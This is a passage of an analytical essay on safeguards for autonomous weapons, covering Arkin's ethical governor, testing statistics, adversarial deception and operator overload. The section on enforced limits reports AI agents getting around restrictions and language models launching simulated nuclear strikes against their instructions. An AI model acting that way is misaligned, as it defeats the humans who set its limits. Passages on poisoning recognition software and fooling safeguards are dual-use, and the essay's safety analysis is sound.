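The best-known monitor of this kind is the *ethical governor*, which takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed it with US Army funding. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe how it handles an attack:

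1. The robot's main controller proposes to fire.
2. The governor converts sensor readings, maps and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It retrieves the active rules. Prohibitions from the law of war are in a long-term memory that nobody can change without two-key permission. The rules of engagement for the mission are in a short-term memory, and they include obligations to attack certain targets as well as prohibitions.
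4. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
5. If no obligation applies, it also blocks the attack.
6. If the attack is still possible, the governor searches for a weapon and a release point that would keep the expected harm acceptable. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

After a block, the robot continues its mission, and the operator receives a notice of the rule responsible.

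In symbols, the governor permits an attack only if all four of these conditions hold:

- *λ* ≥ *τ*
- none of the prohibitions *F*₁, …, *F*ₘ is true
- at least one of the obligations *O*₁, …, *O*ₙ is true
- *H* ≤ *L*(*N*)

Here *λ* is the robot's certainty about what the target is, and *τ* is the minimum certainty for the mission. *H* is the expected collateral damage, *N* is the military necessity of destroying the target on a scale from 1 to 5, and *L*(*N*) is the most damage the governor allows at that level.

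Requiring an obligation before the robot can fire is a good feature because if the robot meets something nobody anticipated, no obligation covers it and the robot holds fire. The prohibitions are weaker because they depend on somebody having recorded the relevant fact. If a new clinic is missing from the map, the governor never produces the statement that the target is near a medical facility, so the prohibition doesn't apply. Engineers could reverse the rule and require positive evidence that the surroundings are clear, but the robot would then make fewer attacks.

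For the last condition, the prototype used a table that set how much collateral damage the governor would accept at each level of necessity. It accepted none at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The team called these values purely hypothetical. A real version would need a ceiling at level 5 too, since some amount of civilian harm would be excessive even for the most valuable target.

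Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in a simulation of an uncrewed plane whose main controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the plane detected enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In the other, a convoy stood between a hospital, a full apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

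The algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and tries a less effective one only if the first would do unacceptable harm. The taxi scenario shows why this order is questionable. The plane also carried four Hellfire missiles, which the algorithm never evaluated. With the team's hypothetical figures, one bomb had a 90 percent chance of stopping the convoy. Each missile had a 20 percent chance, so four would have had about a 59 percent chance if their results were independent (1 − 0.8^4). But the danger radius for civilians was 20 feet for a missile and 2,000 feet for the bomb, so a careful commander might well have chosen the missiles.

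The demonstration shows that the logic works when the information is correct, but not that a robot can get correct information. The team calls accurate identification of targets "a major assumption of this research". Apart from outside intelligence reports, the governor relies on the same sensors as the main controller, so it can separately check whether an action follows the rules but has only a limited ability to catch factual errors.

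The design allows operators to override the rules. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan built a companion program that advises operators on their responsibility before a mission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), their paper on the program, also considers the consequences of overrides. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would receive a message for review after the action, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. He didn't know whether the Pentagon would ever use his architecture.

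### Checking one attack step by step

Imagine a simpler checker on a munition that may attack one model of radar vehicle, inside a marked area, for 30 minutes from 2:00 pm. Nobody may be within 100 metres of the vehicle, not counting the crew inside it. The checker requires 95 percent certainty about the target. At 2:12 the main software proposes an attack, and the checker goes through its conditions:

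1. *Time.* The dive takes ten seconds, so the attack will be over well before 2:30.
2. *Area.* The vehicle is 400 metres inside the boundary, and the position could be wrong by 30 metres at most.
3. *Target.* The radar signal and the camera image match the profile with 97 percent certainty.
4. *Prohibitions.* The thermal camera shows nobody within 100 metres, and the map shows no hospital or other protected site nearby.
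5. *Obligation.* The orders say to attack this model of radar vehicle in this area.
6. *Harm.* With no civilians or civilian buildings in range, the expected civilian harm is zero, which is acceptable at any military value.

The checker permits the attack.

Suppose instead that the thermal camera shows a warm, person-sized shape 40 metres from the vehicle, and the match with the profile has improved to 99 percent. The attack still fails at step 4, because the prohibition applies regardless of how certain the target identification is. The munition keeps circling. If the shape moves out of range by 2:20, the munition can attack then. If it stays, the munition disarms itself at 2:30.

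The shape could be a shepherd or an enemy soldier on a cigarette break. The law treats the two differently, but the checker doesn't need to tell them apart because its rule protects both. The main strength of programmed safeguards is that they can replace a difficult legal judgement with a stricter test that a sensor can carry out, if the army is willing to give up some lawful attacks.

The checker also has to keep working during the dive. In ten seconds a person on foot covers about 15 metres, well within the 100-metre margin. But a car at 54 km/h covers 150 metres and could stop beside the target, so the munition must be able to break off the attack.

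Even in this simple case, the checker depends on a dozen inputs that it can't fully verify.

| Input | Where it comes from | What the checker can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Area and time limit | The officer | That the officer chose them correctly and had the authority to do so |
| Current time | Onboard clock | That the clock is right |
| Position | Satellite navigation or motion sensors | That the signal is genuine and the sensors haven't drifted |
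| Target profile | Engineers and intelligence staff | That no civilian or friendly vehicle fits it |
| Certainty of the match | Recognition software | That "97 percent" means right 97 times in 100 |
| 95 percent threshold | The commander | That the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Absence of people | Thermal camera | That nobody is behind a wall or under a roof |
| Protected sites | Map | That the map is complete and current |
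| Blast radius and accuracy | Weapon tests | That this warhead will perform as the tested ones did |
| Military value | The officer | That destroying the radar still helps |
| Status of the vehicle | An assumption | That the crew hasn't surrendered and the radar doesn't also warn of nuclear attack |
| The checker's own software | The manufacturer | That nobody has altered it, and that a veto really stops the weapon |

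An enemy can try to falsify several of these inputs. Even without interference, some are much harder to obtain reliably than others. A good clock is cheap, and a navigation system can report its own likely error. No sensor can measure the vehicle's status, so the checker has to rely on what people knew at launch.

### What the Pentagon requires

The 2023 text of the Department of Defense directive calls for many of these safeguards but leaves the details to designers. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator before continuing. Designers must also protect it against tampering and hacking, with stronger protection where an unintended engagement could do more damage. The controls must show trained operators what the weapon is doing and how to turn its functions on and off. Relevant staff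 must be able to audit the technology and the data behind it.

The directive requires realistic trials with adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and testers must look for unplanned behaviour. Before the weapon enters service, the military must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct faults discovered later. Software changes require new tests of critical safety features, and someone must watch for changes in the operating environment that would make the old tests inadequate. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the directive has exemptions and a waiver.

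But the directive doesn't set a maximum error rate. It makes one official responsible for establishing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and otherwise requires "sufficient confidence". It also states that minimizing failure doesn't mean "never engaging targets". In the example, the commander could prevent nearly all mistaken attacks by raising the threshold from 95 to 99.99 percent, but the munition would then hardly ever attack a real radar. Two officials who both follow the directive could choose very different thresholds between those two.

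Even a weapon that selects and attacks people can in principle pass review if the reviewers are satisfied that commanders can use it lawfully and with "appropriate levels of human judgment".

### What the Red Cross would ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks testing and review are not enough for some weapons. In 2021 it asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow the rest, with limits on their targets and on the duration, area and scale of their use. States would also have to ensure human supervision and could, for instance, keep the weapons away from civilians.

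When commanders launch an autonomous weapon, they don't know which object will trigger an attack, or exactly where and when. The ICRC therefore argues that they must be confident beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, wherever and whenever the weapon is active. They can be confident of this only if the number of possible outcomes is small. Limiting the weapon to targets such as military radars and warships helps, because these are very likely to remain lawful targets from launch to impact. A hotel is a lawful target only in particular circumstances, such as while troops are staying there, and its appearance doesn't show whether they are.

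People are even harder to classify, because a soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to fire it. Even the white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France treat it as a surrender while Canada and the US treat it as an offer to negotiate.

The ban on unpredictable weapons is less clear. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples, which could cover much of the image-recognition software now on drones. Its most specific concern, however, is software that keeps changing after launch. Software frozen after training doesn't do that, though its users may still be unable to explain why it mistook a bus for a tank. A treaty would have to settle whether the ban covers frozen software, because many new autonomous weapons depend on it.

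The ICRC's position has become somewhat stricter. In 2021 it gave objects that are military by nature as one example of a possible limit on targets, whereas the 2026 paper would allow autonomous weapons to target only such objects. The newer paper also specifies a cap on the number of attacks and adds self-destruction where supervision isn't feasible. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) judged the government experts' draft text a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations, but said that a treaty would need several further elements. An ICRC expert stressed that month that the organization still doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

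States haven't agreed to negotiate such a treaty. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, opposition from the US, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to do so, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Government experts instead have until the end of 2028 to draft a text that may or may not become binding.

### Can rules replace judgement?

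Arkin defends autonomous weapons on humanitarian grounds. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear or anger, which robots don't feel. A soldier who sees a stranger reach into a coat may shoot at once, because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait until it sees a gun, because the army loses only a machine if it waits too long. Arkin concedes that even people find it hard to tell targets from civilians in the confusion of battle, but expects that robots may eventually do it better than soldiers.

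The argument about fear is strong, but it applies best when only the robot is in danger. If the robot is guarding a convoy, holding fire puts the people in the trucks at risk, and its designers face the same dilemma as a human guard. People also choose the threshold *τ*. A commander who is angry or afraid can set it low before the mission, and the robot will then apply it to everyone it encounters.

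Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist and leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, objects that the law's central concepts can't be turned into a program, which he considers a bigger problem than fear and anger. No sensor can detect whether someone is a civilian, and deciding can take common sense and an understanding of what people intend. There is also no objective way to calculate how many civilian lives a military advantage is worth. The ICRC makes a similar argument with the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law still protects the thief from attack if the motive is personal profit, but a thief who wants to help the enemy may be a lawful target during the theft, even though a camera would record the same actions.

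Arkin has answered that this is a limit of present technology, and that getting robots to tell combatants from civilians more reliably is a research problem. He would confine robots to narrow missions where such puzzles are rare, and he has supported a moratorium until they can match human soldiers. He also thinks robots shouldn't have to be perfect, since soldiers misjudge people too.

Arkin and Sharkey disagree partly about which standard of safety to apply. Arkin asks whether robots would do at least as well as human soldiers, while Sharkey is closer to asking whether each attack would be lawful.

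The governor gives each of them some support. Its harm table contains no method for deciding that a target has a military necessity of 2, or that low damage is acceptable at that level. People have to make those judgements, as Sharkey would expect, but they can make them before the mission, with legal advice and without being shot at. Soldiers often have to decide in worse conditions. How well this works depends on how long the judgement stays valid. A judgement about a radar vehicle in an empty desert could easily stay valid for 30 minutes, but one about a person in a doorway may be out of date before the weapon arrives.

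## Why safeguards that pass tests can fail in combat

The checker in the radar example lets a munition attack only if its software is 95 percent certain of the target. Whether that keeps mistakes rare depends on how many real targets are in the area and whether the software's certainty score stays reliable in combat. The number of real targets would matter even without an enemy, and it bears on the premise that programmed limits can keep errors tolerably rare. The score's reliability bears on the premise that those limits keep working in combat.

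### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose drones search an area that contains 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them enemy tanks. Their software detects 95 percent of the tanks and mistakes 2 percent of the other vehicles for tanks. It will pick out 19 tanks and about 20 of the 980 other vehicles. If the drones attack everything the software picks out, slightly more than half of the attacks will hit the wrong vehicle, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95 percent detection and 2 percent false alarms.

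As with false alarms of a nuclear attack, the result depends heavily on how common the real thing is. Only the number of tanks changes between the rows of this table, while the software stays the same.

| Tanks among 1,000 vehicles | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| 20 | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 91% |

Tests may well resemble the top row, because engineers need plenty of tanks to measure how well a weapon detects them. A road far behind the front is more like the bottom row.

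The meaning of a certainty score shifts in the same way. Suppose the software learned from images in which half the vehicles were tanks, and 97 percent of the vehicles it scored as 97 percent likely to be tanks were tanks. In an area where one vehicle in 50 is a tank, only about 40 percent of the vehicles with that score would be tanks. Programmers can correct the scores if they know how common tanks are in the area, but the army often sends the drones to find that out.

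If detection stayed at 95 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000, for only one attack in 100 to hit the wrong vehicle. Alternatively, the army could accept fewer hits. If a stricter threshold cut detection to 60 percent and false alarms to 0.1 percent, the drones would hit 12 tanks and one other vehicle. A general might accept losing seven hits in a quiet month but not during an enemy breakthrough.

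The same arithmetic applies to human gunners, and their false-alarm rate under fire is hard to measure. A weapon could therefore make a disturbing number of mistakes and still meet the standard of doing no worse than soldiers. But a gunner in doubt can sometimes ask a scout or wait for a better view, which is harder for a drone with no radio link and little fuel.

### What clean tests show

Testers also have to establish that the failure rate is low. If a weapon's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

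A safeguard that passes a hundred trials without a failure could still fail 3 percent of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. In a war with 100,000 autonomous attacks a month, a rate of one in 10,000 would still mean about ten mistakes each month.

This much testing is affordable for cheap drones. The drones that hit the Russian bombers in 2025 cost $600 to $1,000 each, so 30,000 of them would cost $18 million to $30 million. At $1 million each, 30,000 missiles would cost $30 billion, so engineers would have to rely mostly on simulation. The Department of Defense directive calls for automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible" when testers recheck safety features after a software change. A simulator can run millions of trials, but only of situations its programmers thought to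 include.

The 30,000 trials are also evidence only about the conditions in which they took place. Scharre gives an example in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line, and all their onboard computers shut down. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

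Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, a similar gap kept an American Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 US soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, a timing error made the battery's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for long without restarting it.

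Each software update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Strictly speaking, 30,000 failure-free trials of version 1 prove nothing about version 2, although engineers can reasonably carry over some confidence if the change was small. An army that updates its drones every few weeks to keep up with the enemy can't repeat the full set of trials each time. The directive requires both quick reprogramming and new tests after changes, and these requirements conflict when the enemy adapts faster than testers can work.

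Inspecting the software could replace some of this testing, but nobody knows how to do it. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons a Soviet missile gave off to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in AI in advance. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have made progress, but they can't yet determine whether a network is safe.

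### Safeguards that fail together

Since no single safeguard is perfect, designers use several. If three safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million cases. But safeguards that rely on the same camera are not independent. If one identifies the target, another looks for people nearby, and the third checks the scene again before the weapon dives, smoke that defeats one will probably defeat the others. The combined failure rate can then approach 1 percent, which is 10,000 times the rate for independent failures.

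This matters even if only a small share of the safeguards' failures have a common cause. If one in ten of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all three, they will fail together about once in 1,000 cases.

Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when a single event disables several safeguards at once. Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which had backup generators in case it lost power and 30-foot walls in case of flooding. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's power and caused waves of more than 40 feet, which knocked out 12 of the 13 generators. Weapons can fail similarly. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British jet after its target recognition, its system for identifying friendly aircraft and its crew all failed.

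Soldiers make mistakes for different reasons and at different times, but 10,000 identical drones share every flaw in their software. An average error rate of one in 1,000 attacks could mean occasional scattered mistakes, or it could mean none for months and then hundreds on the day that snow falls or the enemy repaints its trucks. CNAS therefore advises militaries to consider how much damage all the weapons of one type could do if they failed at once, even if each is less likely to fail than a weapon under human control.

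Analysts at CNA, a US research organization that advises the military, are less worried. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that common fears overlook that armed forces use weapons as one part of a larger process for using force. It judges the risk to civilians and friendly troops from these dangers to be low. CNA (2018) adds that good practices can together form a "safety net" around autonomous weapons.

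This is a good argument because safeguards outside the weapon are more likely to be independent of it. An intelligence officer who rules out a town before launch doesn't rely on the drone's camera, so smoke that blocks the camera doesn't affect the officer's decision. But if the weapon has no radio link, most of these outside safeguards are gone after launch. The analysis also dates from 2018, before armies were using large numbers of cheap drones with image recognition.

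### What combat changes

Combat adds *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and the conditions in which it is used. Older weapons such as the Patriot follow rules that programmers wrote, but image-recognition software learns patterns from examples and may do badly on scenes that don't resemble those examples.

The Pentagon's Maven system, which finds objects in drone and satellite imagery, had this problem in Ukraine. Developers had trained its vision software on images of Afghanistan and the Middle East. When the US tried to use it to monitor refugees at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion, it was not useful, according to a 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group. Developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. They could fix the problem only after people noticed it, and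 nobody can see the mistakes a drone makes when it has no data link.

Even a moderate change in conditions can make a good detector unreliable. Suppose that smoke and winter camouflage reduce detection in the tank example from 95 to 70 percent and raise false alarms from 2 to 10 percent. The drones would then attack 14 tanks and 98 other vehicles. A certainty threshold wouldn't necessarily prevent the mistaken attacks, because learned software can be wrong with high confidence. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, neural networks classified images that looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals or everyday objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, but Americans for Responsible Innovation still considers confident mistakes in unfamiliar conditions a basic weakness of current systems.

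Evidence from the field in 2025 and 2026 is thin, since armies have little reason to publish their error rates. Target recognition is routine in Ukraine, so soldiers presumably find it useful, but it can be useful and still make many mistakes, because a wasted drone costs its owner little. The few known cases of drones choosing their own targets, such as those in Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, are not encouraging. Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions targeting errors in the 2026 air campaign against Iran, in which Maven helped to find targets, though outsiders can't easily tell whether people or software caused them. None of this gives an error rate, so any claim that these weapons are more or less accurate than soldiers is mostly guesswork.

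Jamming can make a geographic limit unreliable. In the earlier example, the radar vehicle was 400 metres inside the permitted area, and the munition's navigation was accurate to within 30 metres. If the enemy blocks satellite navigation, the munition has to estimate its position from its own movements. With an error of 1 percent of the distance flown, that estimate could be off by 500 metres after 50 kilometres, and the checker could no longer confirm that the target was inside the boundary. A cautiously designed munition would then disarm.

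Damage can also make a safeguard fail. A fragment might crack a lens or cut the wire that carries the abort signal. Scharre (2018), in a briefing on autonomous weapons, asked whether a system that fails is "fail-safe or fail-deadly". A weapon that needs a continuous signal to stay armed is closer to fail-safe, because a cut wire disarms it, while one that attacks unless it receives a signal to stop is closer to fail-deadly.

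Even a weapon with perfect vision would have trouble distinguishing civilians and surrendering soldiers from lawful targets. Suppose 2 percent of the enemy soldiers within reach are trying to surrender or too badly wounded to fight. A weapon that recognizes every uniform but not surrender or injury will attack these soldiers as readily as the rest, so about one attack in 50 will be on someone the law protects. Better recognition of uniforms won't lower that figure. Civilians who drive the same trucks as the army or carry rifles to guard their farms create a similar minimum error rate, which depends on the place as well as the software.

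Finally, the weapon will meet enemy machines whose software its makers have never seen. CSIS counts around 400 types of drones in Ukraine's forces. If Russia had as many, there would be 160,000 possible pairings of opposing drone types that neither side could test in advance. That figure excludes software updates and drones that work in groups.

### An enemy who looks for the failures

A weapon has an opponent who gains from its mistakes, unlike a nuclear plant or an airliner, where everyone who works on the system wants it to be safe. The directive allows for this by counting jamming, spoofing (feeding false signals to a system) and decoys among the causes of failure. Under US policy, a weapon has failed if the enemy tricks it into attacking the wrong target, even when every part worked as designed.

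An opponent also makes test statistics less reliable. A flaw that appears by chance in one situation in 10,000 might never show up in tests. But an enemy who learns what triggers it, and can reproduce the trigger, may be able to cause it in most attacks. The 3/*n* rule doesn't cover this case because it holds only if combat presents the same mix of situations as the tests did.

Researchers have shown that such triggers exist. In one demonstration, pieces of tape on a stop sign made image-recognition software classify it as a speed limit sign. An enemy with access to the software's training data could also corrupt that data, so that the software learned the mistake before the war began. A moving weapon with several kinds of sensor is much harder to fool than a program that processes a single image. But an intelligence service that captures some of the weapons can take its time studying them,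 and each trick it finds should work on every weapon with the same software.

The harm that deception does depends on how the safeguard fails. If the enemy disguises its tanks as ambulances, the weapon holds fire and the army using it loses some effectiveness, but if the enemy tricks the weapon into mistaking a bus for a tank, people die. Designers can make the second error rarer by having the weapon attack only when several signs of a target, such as its shape, heat and radio signals, all agree. But this also makes it easier for the enemy to disguise its tanks, which a commander under pressure may not accept.

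Commanders need to know what a weapon will do, but CNAS warns that an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. An opponent who knows that a weapon never fires near a hospital has a reason to park beside one. Enemies can exploit soldiers who obey the law in the same way, but soldiers behave less uniformly, so they are harder to plan around.

### Enforced and instructed limits

How well a limit holds up under all this depends partly on whether it is *enforced* or *instructed*. An enforced limit is built into hardware or a separate program, and it blocks a forbidden attack regardless of what the learned software outputs. An instructed limit relies on the learned software behaving as it was trained or told to.

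An enforced limit is easier to trust because the part that enforces it can be small. CNAS cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce programming errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter's software has more than 20 million lines, so at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, most of them harmless. A 5,000-line program that enforces a limit would probably contain no more than two or three, and engineers could read all of it to look for them.

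Telling an AI system not to do something only makes it less likely to do it. AI developers reported in 2026 that their agents sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task. In the simulations where language models launched nuclear strikes against their instructions, better reasoning didn't fix the problem, according to Fujimoto and Benz. A drone's image-recognition software is less worrying here because it only labels what the camera shows and makes no plans. Command software that makes plans could, for example, get around a limit of one attack per drone by sending ten drones at the same building.

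Unfortunately, the limits that are easiest to enforce are not the ones that protect people most directly.

| Limit | Can a simple device enforce it? | Main weakness in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 30 minutes | Yes, with a clock | Harm within the 30 minutes |
| Make only one attack | Yes, with a counter | The army may launch thousands of weapons |
| Stay inside an area | Yes, if the position is right | Jamming and false position signals |
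| Attack only one type of vehicle | Only in part | Decoys and similar civilian vehicles |
| Hold fire if anyone is nearby | Only in part | People whom the camera can't see |
| Spare soldiers who surrender | No, with current sensors | No dependable signal to detect |

Programmed safeguards work only in part. The rule is easy to enforce, but the facts it needs come from learned software. For example, a separate program can block every attack when a person is within 100 metres, but only if the learned software detects that person.

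Describing such a weapon as having hard limits is therefore somewhat misleading. Its clock and counter firmly limit the total harm it can do, but whether any single attack is correct still depends on the weapon recognizing what it is attacking.

### Are accidents inevitable?

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued that accidents are normal in certain technologies, meaning they are built into the system and will eventually happen, even if rarely. These technologies are *complex*, so their parts can interact in ways nobody expected, and *tightly coupled*, so a failure in one part spreads before people can intervene.

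His standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency cooling couldn't work because somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. This all happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the one stuck open. Each fault was minor and preventable, but such faults could combine in too many ways to foresee.

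According to *Machine Failing*, Perrow's theory also includes a dilemma about authority. A tightly coupled system needs central control because small mishaps spread quickly, but a complex system needs decisions made by people on the spot who understand it, and an organization can't fully have both.

Scharre applies the theory to weapons. In a loosely coupled system, people have time to notice a problem and to break a rule if necessary. But if an autonomous weapon has no data link, nobody can correct it until its mission is over. He concludes that better testing and training can make accidents rarer but can't eliminate them, and that militaries should therefore limit the damage a weapon can do when it fails.

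*High-reliability theory* is more optimistic. Its supporters studied organizations that seem likely to have frequent disasters but don't, such as the crews of US nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. These organizations defer to whoever knows most about a problem, regardless of rank. They study small failures before large ones happen and let experienced people bypass a procedure when it doesn't fit the situation. Some scholars have proposed them as a model for managing autonomous weapons.

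Scharre tested the two theories against each other in his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous weapons and stability*, using more than 25 case studies of complex systems, including Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air and missile defence system. He sided with normal accident theory for fully autonomous weapons because, in wartime, crews have no everyday experience of realistic fighting, an enemy is trying to cause failures, and no human is there to respond flexibly to surprises.

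The last two conditions are hard to dispute. The first is weaker in a long war, since Russian and Ukrainian units use drones every day. But learning from experience requires feedback. An army may learn that a drone missed a tank by seeing the tank still there the next morning, but it may never hear about a farmer killed 20 kilometres behind enemy lines. Armies in such a war will probably improve faster at hitting targets than at avoiding mistaken strikes.

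One weakness of Perrow's theory is that it is difficult to disprove, since its defenders can always say that a safe organization hasn't had its accident yet. Calling accidents inevitable also doesn't specify how often they will happen. They could be inevitable whether they happen once a century or once a week, but only weekly accidents would make a weapon worse than human soldiers. The theory is most useful for judging a weapon by the standard of no catastrophe, because a single accident may be enough to violate it.

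*Machine Failing* criticizes both schools for starting too late. They look mainly at what happens after a military puts a system into service, but one study of military aviation mishaps found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions come while designers are still working out the concept. The US military usually buys software through a *waterfall* process, in which each stage follows the last and users give their opinion near the end, when it is often too late to change the design. The failure at Dhahran fits this account. It happened because the people who wrote the software didn't know how soldiers were using it. That was avoidable, but a better culture in the battery wouldn't have fixed it.

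This suggests bringing operators into the design early and fixing software in small steps. Doing so would prevent some accidents that Perrow's followers might call normal. It would help less against a clever enemy, and frequent changes bring back the problem of testing each new version.

### Where safeguards hold best and worst

Programmed safeguards probably work best when a warship is defending itself against missiles, because few civilian objects fly fast and low toward a ship. Suppose that 900 out of every 1,000 objects that do so in wartime are missiles. With the same 95 percent detection and 2 percent false alarms as in the tank example, the ship's gun would correctly engage 855 missiles and wrongly engage two other objects. The result is better than in the tank example only because a larger share of the objects are real targets.

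Other conditions also help. The gun has a short range, each engagement lasts seconds, and the crew can switch the gun off when the attack is over. Surrender isn't an issue because the target is a machine. US policy reflects these advantages. The directive doesn't require its special senior review for supervised weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases from sudden or massed attacks, if they are meant to attack objects and not people.

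Even where there are few civilians, they can still be hit. The cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988. Longer-range missile defence gives a crew more time to think, but it also brings more airliners and friendly aircraft within reach.

A radar-hunting weapon that searches for longer has more chances to attack the wrong target. CNAS compares the American HARM missile, which a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, with Harpy, which searches for one. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and Harpy for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long. Suppose both use the same seeker, and each civilian or friendly transmitter they encounter has a 0.1 percent chance of being mistaken for a target. If HARM encounters one, the risk of a wrong attack is 0.1 percent. If Harpy encounters 200 before it finds a real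 target, the risk is about 18 percent. A reusable drone with several missiles would be more dangerous still because it could repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition.

Harpy does have the advantage of a distinctive target, because little civilian equipment transmits like a military radar. In a remote area, and with a much shorter time limit, its safeguards might work nearly as well as a ship's.

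Safeguards are weakest when a weapon spends hours in a town searching for people to attack, without a data link. Almost everyone in view is a civilian, so even a very low false-alarm rate produces many wrong attacks. Fighters may wear ordinary clothes, and walls hide bystanders from the camera. Buildings also block position signals, and an enemy who has lived there for years knows the streets in more detail than the weapon's maps show. Limits on operating time and number of attacks would still work, but they would only limit how many people the weapon killed by mistake.

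## What human supervisors can do under time pressure

Current software can't recognize a surrender or detect a bystander behind a wall, so the proposal relies on people to catch what the software misses, and they need time to do that. Suppose one operator oversees 20 munitions and must review a proposed attack from each every four minutes. That is 300 proposed attacks an hour, which leaves an average of 12 seconds for each.

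### Twelve seconds per decision

If *N* munitions each make a proposal every *T* seconds, the operator has *T*/*N* seconds per decision. This time shrinks quickly as the swarm grows or the fighting speeds up.

| Munitions per operator | One proposal each per 10 minutes | Per 4 minutes | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 seconds | 48 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 20 | 30 seconds | 12 seconds | 3 seconds |
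| 100 | 6 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

These are averages, and real proposals bunch together. If proposals arrive at random every 12 seconds on average, and the operator spends ten seconds on each, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 25 seconds before the operator looks at a proposal. A car at 40 km/h covers almost 280 metres in that time.

When an operator is overloaded, the power to veto attacks is a much weaker safeguard than a requirement to approve them. Suppose a proper check takes 30 seconds. The operator with 20 munitions can then check only 120 of the 300 proposals each hour. If the operator is in the loop and must approve each attack, the other 180 don't happen, and commanders will probably press for faster approvals. If the operator is on the loop and can only veto, those 180 attacks go ahead unchecked.

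Approval stops being a check when the operator would accept a bad proposal as readily as a good one. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. If the munitions attacked without waiting, this rule would exclude three of the nine combinations in the table. But the research behind these figures includes a laboratory study of drivers, and taking in a traffic scene is easier than judging whether a truck belongs to an army. The crews in two well-documented accidents also had far more than five seconds.

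### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

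On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent the radio signal that prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves, but got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

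The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that several things had gone wrong at once:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met them.
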